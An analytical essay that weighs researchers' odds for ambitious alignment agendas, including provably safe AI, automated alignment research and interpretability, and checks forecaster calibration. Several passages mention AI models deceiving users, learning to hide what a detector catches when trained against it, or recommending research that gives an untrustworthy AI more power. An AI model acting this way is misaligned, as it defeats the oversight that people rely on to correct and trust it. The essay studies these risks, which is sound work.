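Kolly and Segerie list four hypotheses behind the original plan. The first, *scientific sufficiency*, is that people can build a world model accurate enough that behaviour that is safe in the model is also safe in reality, and efficient enough to train an AI on. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, but he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He argued that the model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because an AI that had passed the safety check wouldn't run risky physics experiments.

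Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found the comparison with the collider very implausible. In a review of Kolly and Segerie's post, he asked how the method would handle a factory that makes robots. He thought running such a factory was about the least a useful AI should be able to do, and he doubted that anyone could make it provably safe this way. Dalrymple has since described a larger effort. In 2026 he imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the model with AI's help. The upper end of that range is far more people than the collider took.

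Finding people who understand the mathematics is also a problem. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood her main work on infra-Bayesianism, which would make it hard to run an international project that relied on that work.

*Deontic sufficiency* is the hypothesis that people can write rules that are enough to prevent catastrophe without describing everything they value. Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which a person who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He hopes to define harm as crossing certain boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A rule against crossing them would cover violence and pandemics. It would probably also stop the AI from curing cancer, because the treatment would have to cross the body's boundary.

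Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone had a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to depend on such rules for decades while the AI was reshaping the world, and asked who would negotiate them and how much weight each country, religion or generation would get. Greenblatt, a strong critic of the plan, didn't list the hypothesis that such rules can be found among his main disagreements, so he may think this is the easier part.

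*Feasible model checking* is the hypothesis that people, or more likely computers, can find the proofs. Kolly and Segerie saw rapid progress, since the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But methods for checking AI agents worked only in simple environments, and the two didn't know whether a few years would be enough to extend them. Greenblatt doubted this hypothesis as well.

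An AI could make the proofs easier by searching for a *certificate*, an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose engineers want to know whether a power grid will stabilize after a disturbance. An AI could look for a quantity that keeps falling until the grid is stable, just as the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl falls until the ball comes to rest. Checking that the quantity always falls is much easier than finding it, and once it has been checked, nobody has to simulate every possible disturbance. In Ammann's thesis, certificates like this are an important part of the new tools.

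The last hypothesis, *time-bounded optimisation*, is that training can produce an AI that works until a deadline and then stops, because its reward would turn negative if it kept going. The AI in overall charge might run for a week at a time, and the smaller agents under it for a minute. Dalrymple describes this as a shutdown timer. It would avoid the harder problem of making an AI that lets people switch it off at any time. This hypothesis has attracted less criticism than the others, but it depends on training an AI that pursues the reward as written, which alignment researchers don't know how to guarantee.

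### Whether the hypotheses stand or fall together

The original plan needs all four hypotheses to be true, so its odds depend on how likely each one is and how they are related. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance.

| How the hypotheses are related | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 6% |
| They all depend on how good AI becomes at formal mathematics | 21% |
| They are either all true or all false | 50% |
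| Two of them can't both be true | 0% |

The second row assumes a 50 percent chance that AI becomes good enough at formal mathematics in time. Each of the four hypotheses has an 80 percent chance of being true if that happens and a 20 percent chance otherwise, so the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.8^4 + 0.5 × 0.2^4, or about 21 percent.

Two of Dalrymple's hypotheses depend heavily on AI's mathematical ability, because an AI that is good at formal mathematics could help to write the world model and to find the proofs. AI has become much better at formal mathematics since 2023, so the odds of both hypotheses should have risen together. That ability helps much less with deciding which rules would prevent a catastrophe, or with getting a trained AI to stop on time.

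These two hypotheses can also conflict, because adding detail to a world model makes it more accurate but also makes it harder to prove anything about the model. There may be one model that is accurate enough and a simpler one that is easy enough to check, but no single model that is both. Someone who judged the two hypotheses separately could find each likely and miss this possibility.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, was sceptical that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but thought the plan was "maybe feasible" if they did. He considered that rare, and it is real praise, because many alignment proposals would leave the world in danger even if the research succeeded. Soares gave no percentages, but if, for illustration, "skeptical" meant 10 percent and "maybe feasible" meant 50 percent, the plan would have a 5 percent chance.

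The second part includes getting AI companies to use the method. Kolly and Segerie expected the method to be so slow and expensive that the leading companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Greenblatt doubted that this would be politically possible even if all the technical work succeeded, and Dalrymple now largely agrees with him about the politics.

### What advocates offer instead of odds

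Ammann's thesis describes the programme as "a set of bets about a moving target" but doesn't attach probabilities to them. Dalrymple was also the lead author of a 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI", written with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, among others. None of them appears to have published odds that the approach will succeed, nor does Steve Omohundro, who has written with Tegmark on provably safe systems. In *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024), an interview for The Gradient Podcast, Dalrymple discussed different levels of safety for world models, specifications and verifiers. Such levels can indicate how much protection a design would give, but not how likely anyone is to build it.

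Dalrymple came closest to stating odds when he forecast that the plan would take 5 to 10 years. If the deadline is the end of 2028 and every date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2032 is equally likely, the plan would have a 20 percent chance of being ready in time, or 10 percent if there's also an even chance that it would never work. Dalrymple recalls that the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy called the plan hopeless and expected it to take 30 to 60 years, which would make the chance practically zero. Dalrymple has also said that the plan needed to be ready already, which implies that he, too, now considers its chance of meeting the deadline very low.

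Greenblatt remembers a more specific disagreement with Dalrymple, about whether AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year with no human help, at more than a tenth of its normal productivity. He recalls that Dalrymple was much more hopeful, while he himself was very sceptical and wasn't sure how much the question mattered to the plan, because people would still have to prove that the factory was safe. But the disagreement suggests that Dalrymple expects more from existing AI than some of his critics do, which would make him more optimistic about anything that relies on AI's help.

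### The 2023 roadmap and what happened

Dalrymple gave Kolly and Segerie a timetable in which everything happened as fast as possible, so missing its early dates doesn't mean the plan failed. One of the two writers checked the timetable around the start of 2025.

| Stage | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly not done by early 2025 |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | ARIA's funding took their place |
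| Companies jointly agree to invest more | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Government money and a paper with famous co-authors, but no sign of a joint agreement |
| International consortium builds the system | By 2029 | Dalrymple no longer considers this kind of coordination feasible |

The reviewer was more positive about the third stage and thought it had almost been reached, because Dalrymple had raised so much money and won over scientists such as Bengio. But the roadmap called an agreement among companies "the critical thing", and a public research grant doesn't commit any company to use the results.

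The reviewer worried most about the lack of prototypes. The roadmap had included a toy version of the method based on the video game Super Mario. The reviewer wrote that if this was easy, someone should have done it within two years, and if it was hard, that was worth knowing too. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy for half a year replied that he had no idea what the Super Mario project could mean, and that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Greenblatt had also wanted small prototypes aimed at the main points of disagreement. He expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early.

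The theoretical work has gone better. In July 2026 Dalrymple expected a thesis of several hundred pages that September, setting out the mathematics for combining models of different kinds and scales. Programmers had also begun work on a database that checks proofs as large numbers of AI agents write them. He said the programme was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, but there was nothing yet that anyone could use to model the world. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is therefore still almost untested.

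### ARIA's change of aims

ARIA originally set out to demonstrate a different way of deploying AI, in which a "gatekeeper" AI would keep other AI agents within agreed limits (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). Success was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through such systems. In April 2025, nine teams across the UK were working on guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

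AI then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and put more into general tools that any capable AI could use. This moved £18 million from machine learning to tools, according to Ammann's thesis. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as power grids. It had designed that work partly on the assumption, which it now considers false, that companies might not make the most dangerous kinds of AI openly available.

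Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it from the start, now directs it. She writes in her thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with computer security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents, as well as code that runs on millions of Android devices.

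This goal has a much better track record than modelling the world. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software components, including an operating system's core, withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. The work of writing proofs has always grown too fast as programs get larger, but AI may now be able to do most of it. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says the security projects will run in eight-week sprints, so they should start producing evidence fairly soon.

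Ammann counts the Safeguarded AI programme as a success, in the narrow sense, if it produces convincing demonstrations on important systems, and the tools behind them, before it ends in December 2027. This is much more likely than the original goal of an AI with a proof that it won't cause a catastrophe anywhere in the world. An advocate could reasonably give the new goal a 70 percent chance and the original one 2 percent, and describe either figure as the chance that Safeguarded AI succeeds.

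The new version also relies more on other people's alignment work. Kolly and Segerie presented the original plan as an answer for a world where ordinary training can't make language models safe. Ammann doesn't want people to trust AI blindly, but she says how much it can help them still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme is watching whether existing alignment methods keep working, and whether it should assume the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

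### Dalrymple's lower estimate of extinction

In January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He used the lower figure himself that month in the dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* and said the risk was still unacceptable. The notes to his July interview quote him as putting it below 5 percent.

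Dalrymple had changed his mind about AI's values. For years he thought AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go without learning from human games, showed that an AI could be very capable without having human values. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing first. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour also from January, he said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the best models had grasped what it means to be good. He calls this a natural abstraction, a phrase he learned from Wentworth. He now expects models that improve themselves to become morally better as well as more capable.

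Dalrymple's evidence includes the public finding that training a model to write insecure code can also make it praise Hitler. This suggests that models represent good and bad behaviour of many kinds along a single scale, and he infers that the effects of training on good behaviour should spread in the same way. But much of his confidence comes from very long conversations with the models, and he grants that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. He also thinks existing tests measure the quality he has in mind poorly or not at all.

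Alfour objected that models regularly lie to him, and that people who spend so long talking to them gradually adopt the models' way of seeing things. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users, but compared them to a student who understands calculus and still makes mistakes in exams. He also agreed that the conversations had changed him, and said he had deliberately let them do so to learn more. An outsider with only the public evidence has much less reason than Dalrymple to move from 45 percent to 6.5 percent.

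The new, lower estimate of extinction risk reduces the expected benefit of his programme. Suppose the programme adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a technical solution that would halve the risk. If the risk is 45 percent, the middle of his old range, the programme lowers it by 2.25 percentage points (0.1 × 0.5 × 45). If the risk is 6.5 percent, the programme lowers it by about 0.33 points, roughly one-seventh as much, even though its odds of success are the same. To provide as much benefit as before, it would have to add 69 points to the chance of a solution instead of 10.

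Dalrymple's opinion of the technical work has stayed much the same while his extinction estimate has fallen sharply, because modeling a power grid accurately, or finding a proof about it, doesn't depend on whether language models have good values. Trustworthy AI would indirectly make technical success more likely, since it would be more useful for writing specifications and world models. But people who are less afraid of AI have less reason to accept an expensive safety method. Dalrymple says that getting everyone to hold back would be very easy if they all believed the risk was 50 percent or more, but that the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. He also thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ruled out an agreement to slow down.

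The halving in the example may be wrong too, because the remaining risk is of a different kind. Dalrymple now expects both trustworthy and rogue AI, and wants the trustworthy systems to use proofs to cooperate and to rebuild critical software so that rogue ones can't break into it. The notes to his interview list the dangers he still sees, including biological weapons, a military first strike, and competition between solar farms and farmland. Secure software would do little about the last two. Another danger on the list is that he is wrong about the models' values. A funder who thinks he is quite likely wrong about them could accept everything he says about the technical work but use her own estimate of the risk, and so value the original research several times more highly than he now does.

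## Figures for ambitious interpretability and automated alignment research

Jan Leike was more hopeful about automating alignment research than most theorists were about their own agendas. In July 2023, three weeks after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team that he would co-lead, he gave an 85 percent chance that some version of the team's plan would align superintelligence. OpenAI closed the team ten months later. Some advocates of ambitious interpretability have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects researchers to understand AI well enough to vouch for it, but Leo Gao at OpenAI still thinks the attempt is worthwhile.

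### Superalignment's plan and deadline

The team planned to hand alignment research over to a trustworthy AI that was about as good at it as a person. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike worked backwards from a deadline of mid-2027:

- By mid-2025, the team would know which techniques could align an automated researcher, and most of the remaining work would be engineering.
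- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished the automated researcher.
- By mid-2027, it would have used the automated researcher to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

If AI were not capable enough by then, the project would take longer, but Leike thought the problem would also be less urgent. His team had already tried using GPT-4 for help and found it not very useful.

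To meet OpenAI's test of success, the team had to convince machine-learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. It could therefore have failed this test even if it had found a working method.

Leike wanted to automate 99 or even 99.9 percent of the work, because the people doing the rest limit the pace. If AI does 90 percent of a project instantly, the other 10 percent still takes as long as before, so the project can go at most 10 times as fast. At 99 percent the limit is 100 times, and at 99.9 percent it is 1,000 times.

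### How Leike arrived at 85 percent

Leike told Filan that he would probably have said 60 percent a year earlier. Going from 60 to 85 percent raises the odds from 3:2 to 17:3, which is justified only if the year's evidence was nearly four times as likely in a world where the plan works as in one where it doesn't.

Leike drew much of his optimism from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast the same month, he said that when he began an early project on RLHF, he thought it would probably not work that well in the time available. It worked well, and people later preferred a small model trained this way to the basic version of GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger.

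Leike doesn't think RLHF can align superintelligence, because people can't judge work they don't understand. But he argues that its success on today's systems should make him more optimistic, since its failure would have made him more pessimistic. The logic is sound, but the success is little evidence against a theory that always implied RLHF would work on weak models and fail on strong ones.

His other reasons concerned the plan itself. In his view, researchers could measure progress on parts of the problem and had to align only a system about as smart as themselves. He expected language models to become very good at research, since most of it involves reading and writing text. He also thought that judging alignment research is easier than doing it, just as choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one.

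The plan depends heavily on people's ability to judge research, because an untrustworthy AI could recommend a technique that looks sound but gives the AI more power. Leike's team hoped to help people judge research by training models to criticise other models' work. In an earlier experiment, critiques from a version of GPT-3.5 helped people find 50 percent more flaws in summaries.

The team also had a way to check whether the critiques were complete. Researchers plant bugs in some code samples, train one copy of a model to tell flawed code from sound code, and ask another copy to write critiques. If the first copy detects many bugs that the critiques don't mention, the model isn't reporting everything it can detect.

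Filan worried that training might produce critiques that only sound right, since people would reward those too. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things the team had to work out. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model with a harmless goal to see whether the methods caught it.

Errors could also build up as each AI aligns the next. If the plan needs five such handovers and any failure ruins it, each must succeed about 97 percent of the time for the plan to have an 85 percent chance of success (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). That is less demanding than it sounds if the handovers aren't independent, because a trustworthy AI should make the next handover more likely to succeed. But the first handover is then extremely important, and people have to judge it largely by themselves.

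### What the 85 percent referred to

Leike gave no date for his 85 percent figure. The plan presumably has to work before someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, but nobody knows when that deadline falls. "Some version" of the plan also leaves a lot of room for changes.

Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the project a 15 percent chance. Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder. If the market's 15 percent and Leike's 85 percent were both right, the team would have had about an 18 percent chance (15/85) of meeting its deadline even if the plan was eventually going to work. The traders may also have thought the plan was less likely to work than Leike did.

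Wiblin asked Leike for the probability of a very bad outcome from AI. Leike said his answer would depend more on his mood than on the state of the world. When Wiblin offered his own range of 10 to 90 percent, Leike said he would probably give the same one.

The 85 percent is hard to reconcile with the top of that range, though not with the bottom. If the plan has an 85 percent chance of success and catastrophe has a 90 percent chance, then there is at least a 75 percent chance that the plan succeeds and catastrophe happens anyway. Someone could believe that, because people might misuse an aligned AI, but it would mean that solving the technical problem does little to make the world safe.

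### Why the team's closure says little about its method

Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, signed OpenAI's optimistic announcement, which gave no probability of success. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

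OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to that much, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). One of them said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

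The team had too few resources to properly test its more ambitious ideas. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. The team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years.

A team can lose an argument over chips whether or not its research plan is sound. Suppose OpenAI was 30 percent likely to close the team if the plan would eventually have worked, and 40 percent likely if it wouldn't, because poor results make a team easier to cut. Someone who was 85 percent confident in the plan before the closure should still be about 81 percent confident afterward.

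The closure matters much more for odds given on the four-year goal, because those odds had to include the chance that OpenAI would keep its promise. Leike had told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team could make a strong case for more computing power if it had a good plan for using it. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI turned the team down while the team was still far below its promised share. Leike may therefore have misjudged OpenAI's willingness to provide computing power rather than the prospects of the research.

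### What has happened to the plan since

Leike took the idea to Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he wrote that he had never been so optimistic. Read literally, that might put him above 85 percent, but he was writing about alignment as a whole, not the plan he had rated in 2023.

By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts used to study how models behave. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. In that sense, Leike's 2023 timetable has been fairly accurate. Chen and colleagues found that AI agents can now also invent good methods for problems that researchers know how to score.

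Progress has been much slower on what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer. He counts alignment research as one of these tasks. His team worked on overseeing AI at them for much of 2025 but made little progress. He suggests working around the problem by making more of the research measurable, or by letting models try many ideas and keeping the most interesting results.

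He also notes that deciding what is worth doing takes only a small part of his team's time. But that part would limit the gain from automating everything else. If it took 5 percent of the time and people still had to do it, research could go at most 20 times as fast, far short of 1,000 times.

One reader raised the more serious problem that thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. The models would also make too many small judgements, such as which results to plot, for people to check them all. If the reader is right, running more copies would produce more research without making it much more trustworthy.

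Researchers also disagree about how much ambitious work is still needed. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative research. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, agrees with Leike that the crucial problem is overseeing AI smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do.

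### How much understanding interpretability needs

Interpretability had a supporting role in the Superalignment plan. Leike thought there was a good chance of solving alignment by studying only how models behave. He wanted interpretability mainly so that researchers could look inside a model they had aligned by other means and check for signs of deception.

Even that requires covering the whole network without missing important details. In 2023, OpenAI tried to do both by having GPT-4 describe what each of about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 responded to. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and OpenAI scored the description by how accurate the predictions were. Most descriptions weren't very good, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

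Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a model well enough to vouch for its safety, which is much harder than sometimes catching a deceptive model. If researchers could explain 95 percent of a network's behaviour, they could probably find and fix many faults. But they couldn't guarantee that the network was safe, because whatever makes it dangerous might be in the other 5 percent.

This helps explain why Nanda gave up the larger goal but not the field. He helped found the field, and Wiblin summarises his current view as "probably dead" for its most ambitious vision. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that models had turned out too messy and complicated for him to see a realistic path to robust guarantees, but that interpretability had already produced useful safety tools and could produce many more.

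Nanda's favourite example is the probe, a simple detector that researchers train on a network's internal activity to recognise something such as deception. He told 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but actually work, and that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. A probe doesn't have to explain the network, so it can succeed even if full understanding is impossible.

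His team's case for changing course also depends on where extra effort does the most good. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges more researchers to follow the team "on the margin", meaning that the next person to join the field should probably do practical work. Someone could accept this and still want a few people to keep pursuing full understanding.

One reader objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how people will use them. The reader imagined asking Newton or Darwin, before they had developed their theories, to predict how those theories would change the world, and to consider only plans that might produce results within ten years. This is a good argument for basic research in general, but it is weaker for anyone who expects superhuman AI within a few years, since a theory that arrives later may be no use.

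Gao still supports the ambitious goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that explanations are becoming simpler and more faithful to what networks do, and that claims that the programme has failed are exaggerated. He and Nanda seem to disagree mainly about whether this progress can continue until the explanations are complete. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought the failure to explain most of a model's performance showed that success was far off, but granted that it's hard to be very confident a new field won't work.

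Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described benefits that lie between Nanda's goals and Gao's. In an essay on interpretability, he writes that developers who could look inside models might be able to block all "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) systematically, instead of finding each one by trial and error as they do now. That would take much more than a probe, but might not require understanding everything in the network. His best-known number, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", is an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, not of the chance that interpretability will work.

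### Why Christiano prefers his own approach

Christiano considers ambitious interpretability quite similar to ARC's research, especially when the aim is a tool so reliable that developers could train models against it. Training against a tool means penalising the model whenever the tool detects a problem. With an ordinary tool, the model may learn to hide what the tool detects, which is why Leike wanted to keep interpretability as a separate check.

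Christiano thinks ARC's approach is "significantly more likely to pan out" than ambitious interpretability. He hasn't given a figure for ambitious interpretability, but if he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance, he presumably thinks the chance of comparable success there is well under 10 percent.

He didn't explain the comparison, but one difference between the approaches probably matters a lot. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Researchers would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, the essay argues, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

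ARC avoids this objection because its explanations are for computers and can be as large as the model itself. But ARC can't yet find such explanations for even the simplest trained networks, while Gao's team can already explain some simple behaviours. An outsider could reasonably think ARC has the better answer in principle and still doubt that it is closer to success.

### The figures together

The following table lists these estimates and those of the theorists, but leaves out estimates of takeover or extinction. A blank means the statement didn't include that detail.

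| Who | When | Success event | Deadline | Figure | How they reached it, or what they said instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker in a talk on MIRI's research | By 2013 | People manage to build safeguards for AI | | 40% | One of four estimates that multiply to about 7% |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | MIRI's kind of research saves the world | | Above 1 in 2,000 | Doesn't take on long projects at worse odds |
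| Wentworth | December 2021 | His plan works | AGI, probably 10–15 years away | Above 50% | Extrapolated his progress and allowed for delays |
| Yudkowsky | April 2022 | Humanity solves alignment | | | Called survival "unattainable" |
| Leike | 2022 | Some version of OpenAI's plan aligns superintelligence | | About 60% | Recalled a year later |
| Wentworth | December 2022 | Alignment researchers mostly work on decoding networks' internal language | End of 2024 | 40% | |
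| Dalrymple | 2022 | His plan for provably safe AI is ready | | | Expected it to take 5–10 years |
| Kosoy | 2023 | Her programme leads to a solution | | | "Fairly optimistic", given its progress so far |
| Leike and Sutskever | July 2023 | OpenAI solves the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Mid-2027 | | Optimistic, but "not guaranteed to succeed" |
| Leike | July 2023 | Some version of OpenAI's plan aligns superintelligence | | 85% | Five reasons that he gave Filan |
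| Play-money market | July 2023 | The Superalignment project succeeds | Mid-2027 | 15% | Traders' bets |
| Nanda | 2025 | People understand models well enough to give guarantees | | | "Probably dead", in Wiblin's summary |
| Gao | 2025 | People fully understand neural networks | | | "Might not even be possible", but progress is encouraging |
| Leike | January 2026 | Alignment in general | | | More optimistic than ever |
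| Christiano | August 2026 | Explaining a network isn't much harder than training it | | Below 50% | The history of mathematics |
| Christiano | August 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | Before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete | About 10% | Judgement, informed by two main bets |
| Christiano | August 2026 | Ambitious interpretability succeeds | | | Significantly less likely than ARC's approach |

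Leike and Christiano may not disagree much, even though Leike's figure is 85 percent and Christiano's is 10. Leike was rating a broad plan that could use whatever methods turned out to work, while Christiano was rating a backup in case existing methods fail. Christiano gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which leaves a 70 to 80 percent chance that they keep working at least until then. That is much closer to Leike's figure, although Leike was also counting on those methods to produce a solution for superintelligence.

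## Checking whether advocates' estimates are calibrated

Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many outcomes, and ambitious alignment research has produced hardly any. Christiano also expects ARC to fall short of its most ambitious goals, so failure would be only weak evidence against his 10 percent estimate.

### How many failures it would take

Suppose an advocate gives an agenda a 10 percent chance of success and a critic gives it 3 percent. The advocate therefore gives failure a 90 percent chance and the critic gives it 97 percent, so a failure would favour the critic's estimate by a factor of 0.97 / 0.90, or about 1.08. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then raise the critic's chance of being right from 50 to 52 percent.

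If several such agendas fail independently, the factors multiply. After n failures in a row, the factor is

(0.97 / 0.90)^n

| Failures in a row | Chance of this if the true odds are 10% | Chance of this if the true odds are 3% | Factor favouring 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 4% | 40% | 9.5 |

If an advocate gives each agenda a 10 percent chance of success and a critic gives it 3 percent, about thirty failures with no successes would favour the critic by nearly ten to one. But even if the critic is right, there's a 60 percent chance that at least one of the thirty succeeds. A single success favours the advocate by a factor of 3.3 (0.10 / 0.03), which cancels about 16 failures.

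The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent either. If superhuman AI arrived early, it could end thirty agendas at once, which would be strong evidence about the deadline but only weak evidence about the research plans.

High estimates are easier to test than low ones. Leike gave his plan an 85 percent chance of success. If the plan fails, that outcome will have been 3.3 times as likely under a 50 percent estimate as under his (0.50 / 0.15). It would take 16 failures to provide equally strong evidence for an estimate of 3 percent over one of 10 percent.

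These checks assume that somebody can tell whether an agenda has failed. Leike gave his odds for "some version" of a plan and set no date. Christiano's three conditions are more precise, but a judge would still have to decide which questions ought to be straightforward for anyone who understood a model. ARC's work could also still be unfinished when superhuman AI arrives, which would be too late for a score to help anyone choose what to fund.

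A catastrophe would prevent anyone from scoring the estimates. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem when they looked for things to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) writes that they wanted a prediction that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". In the comments, Christiano offered a 25 percent chance that the economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so he would have little time to use the winnings.

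Catastrophe could also bias the track record, because only survivors can check it. Suppose an agenda has a 10 percent chance of success, and catastrophe is 90 percent likely if it fails and 10 percent likely if it succeeds. The agenda succeeds in 10 of 100 possible futures, and people survive in 9 of those. It fails in the other 90, and people survive in 9 of those too. Survivors would therefore see success half the time and conclude that the 10 percent estimate was much too low. The effect is small under less pessimistic assumptions. If catastrophe is 20 percent likely after a failure and 10 percent likely after a success, survivors would see success 11 percent of the time.

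### Lead researchers forecasting their own trials

We can't soon check advocates' estimates against the outcomes of alignment agendas, but in some other fields researchers have checked people's forecasts about their own projects. The closest comparison may be medicine, where a trial can fail because the idea is wrong or because the work runs late.

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead researchers of 4,443 newly registered trials to estimate the probability of three events: a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main outcome, recruitment of the planned number of patients, and completion by the planned date. Of those researchers, 740 replied.

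| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72% | 13% |

Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The lead researchers averaged 0.25 on whether the treatment would work, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on timing. Someone who knew nothing about the individual trials but always answered 27 percent, the share of trials in a larger sample that had finished on time, would have scored 0.14 on timing.

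The researchers could predict somewhat which treatments would work. When one trial showed a benefit and another didn't, the successful trial had the higher forecast about three times in four. They were less able to predict timing. When one trial finished on schedule and another didn't, the one on schedule had the higher forecast only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Christiano's 10 percent estimate covers both whether ARC's ideas are right and whether its researchers will finish before superhuman AI arrives. The trials suggest that he may be reasonably good at judging whether the ideas are promising but much worse at judging how long the work will take.

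Low forecasts also have some support. Benjamin and colleagues found that researchers who were extremely pessimistic about recruitment or timing were more accurate than those who gave moderate answers. But this doesn't show much insight, because when only 13 percent of trials finish on time, anyone who says 10 percent will do well. Giving that answer for every trial would have scored about 0.12.

Five out of six researchers didn't reply to the survey, and those who did had no reward for being accurate. Some may have wanted to sound confident about their own trial, in which case their private expectations were more realistic than their answers.

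It's also unclear how much of the optimism comes from people judging their own projects. According to McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018), cancer experts who forecast more than a dozen trials were inaccurate too, but if anything they were too pessimistic. That fits the idea that people are optimistic mainly about their own work. But Benjamin and colleagues mention a study of neurologists in which people working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. It's still sensible to ask an outsider for a second opinion on an agenda, but their estimate won't necessarily be lower or more accurate.

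### What happens to people who say 10 percent

Most of the lead researchers gave fairly high odds, so their average error is a poor guide to people who give low ones. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) provides better evidence. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, how likely each paper was to be accepted. They told the authors that the conference had accepted about 21 percent of submissions over the previous four years, and collected 9,907 forecasts for 6,278 papers.

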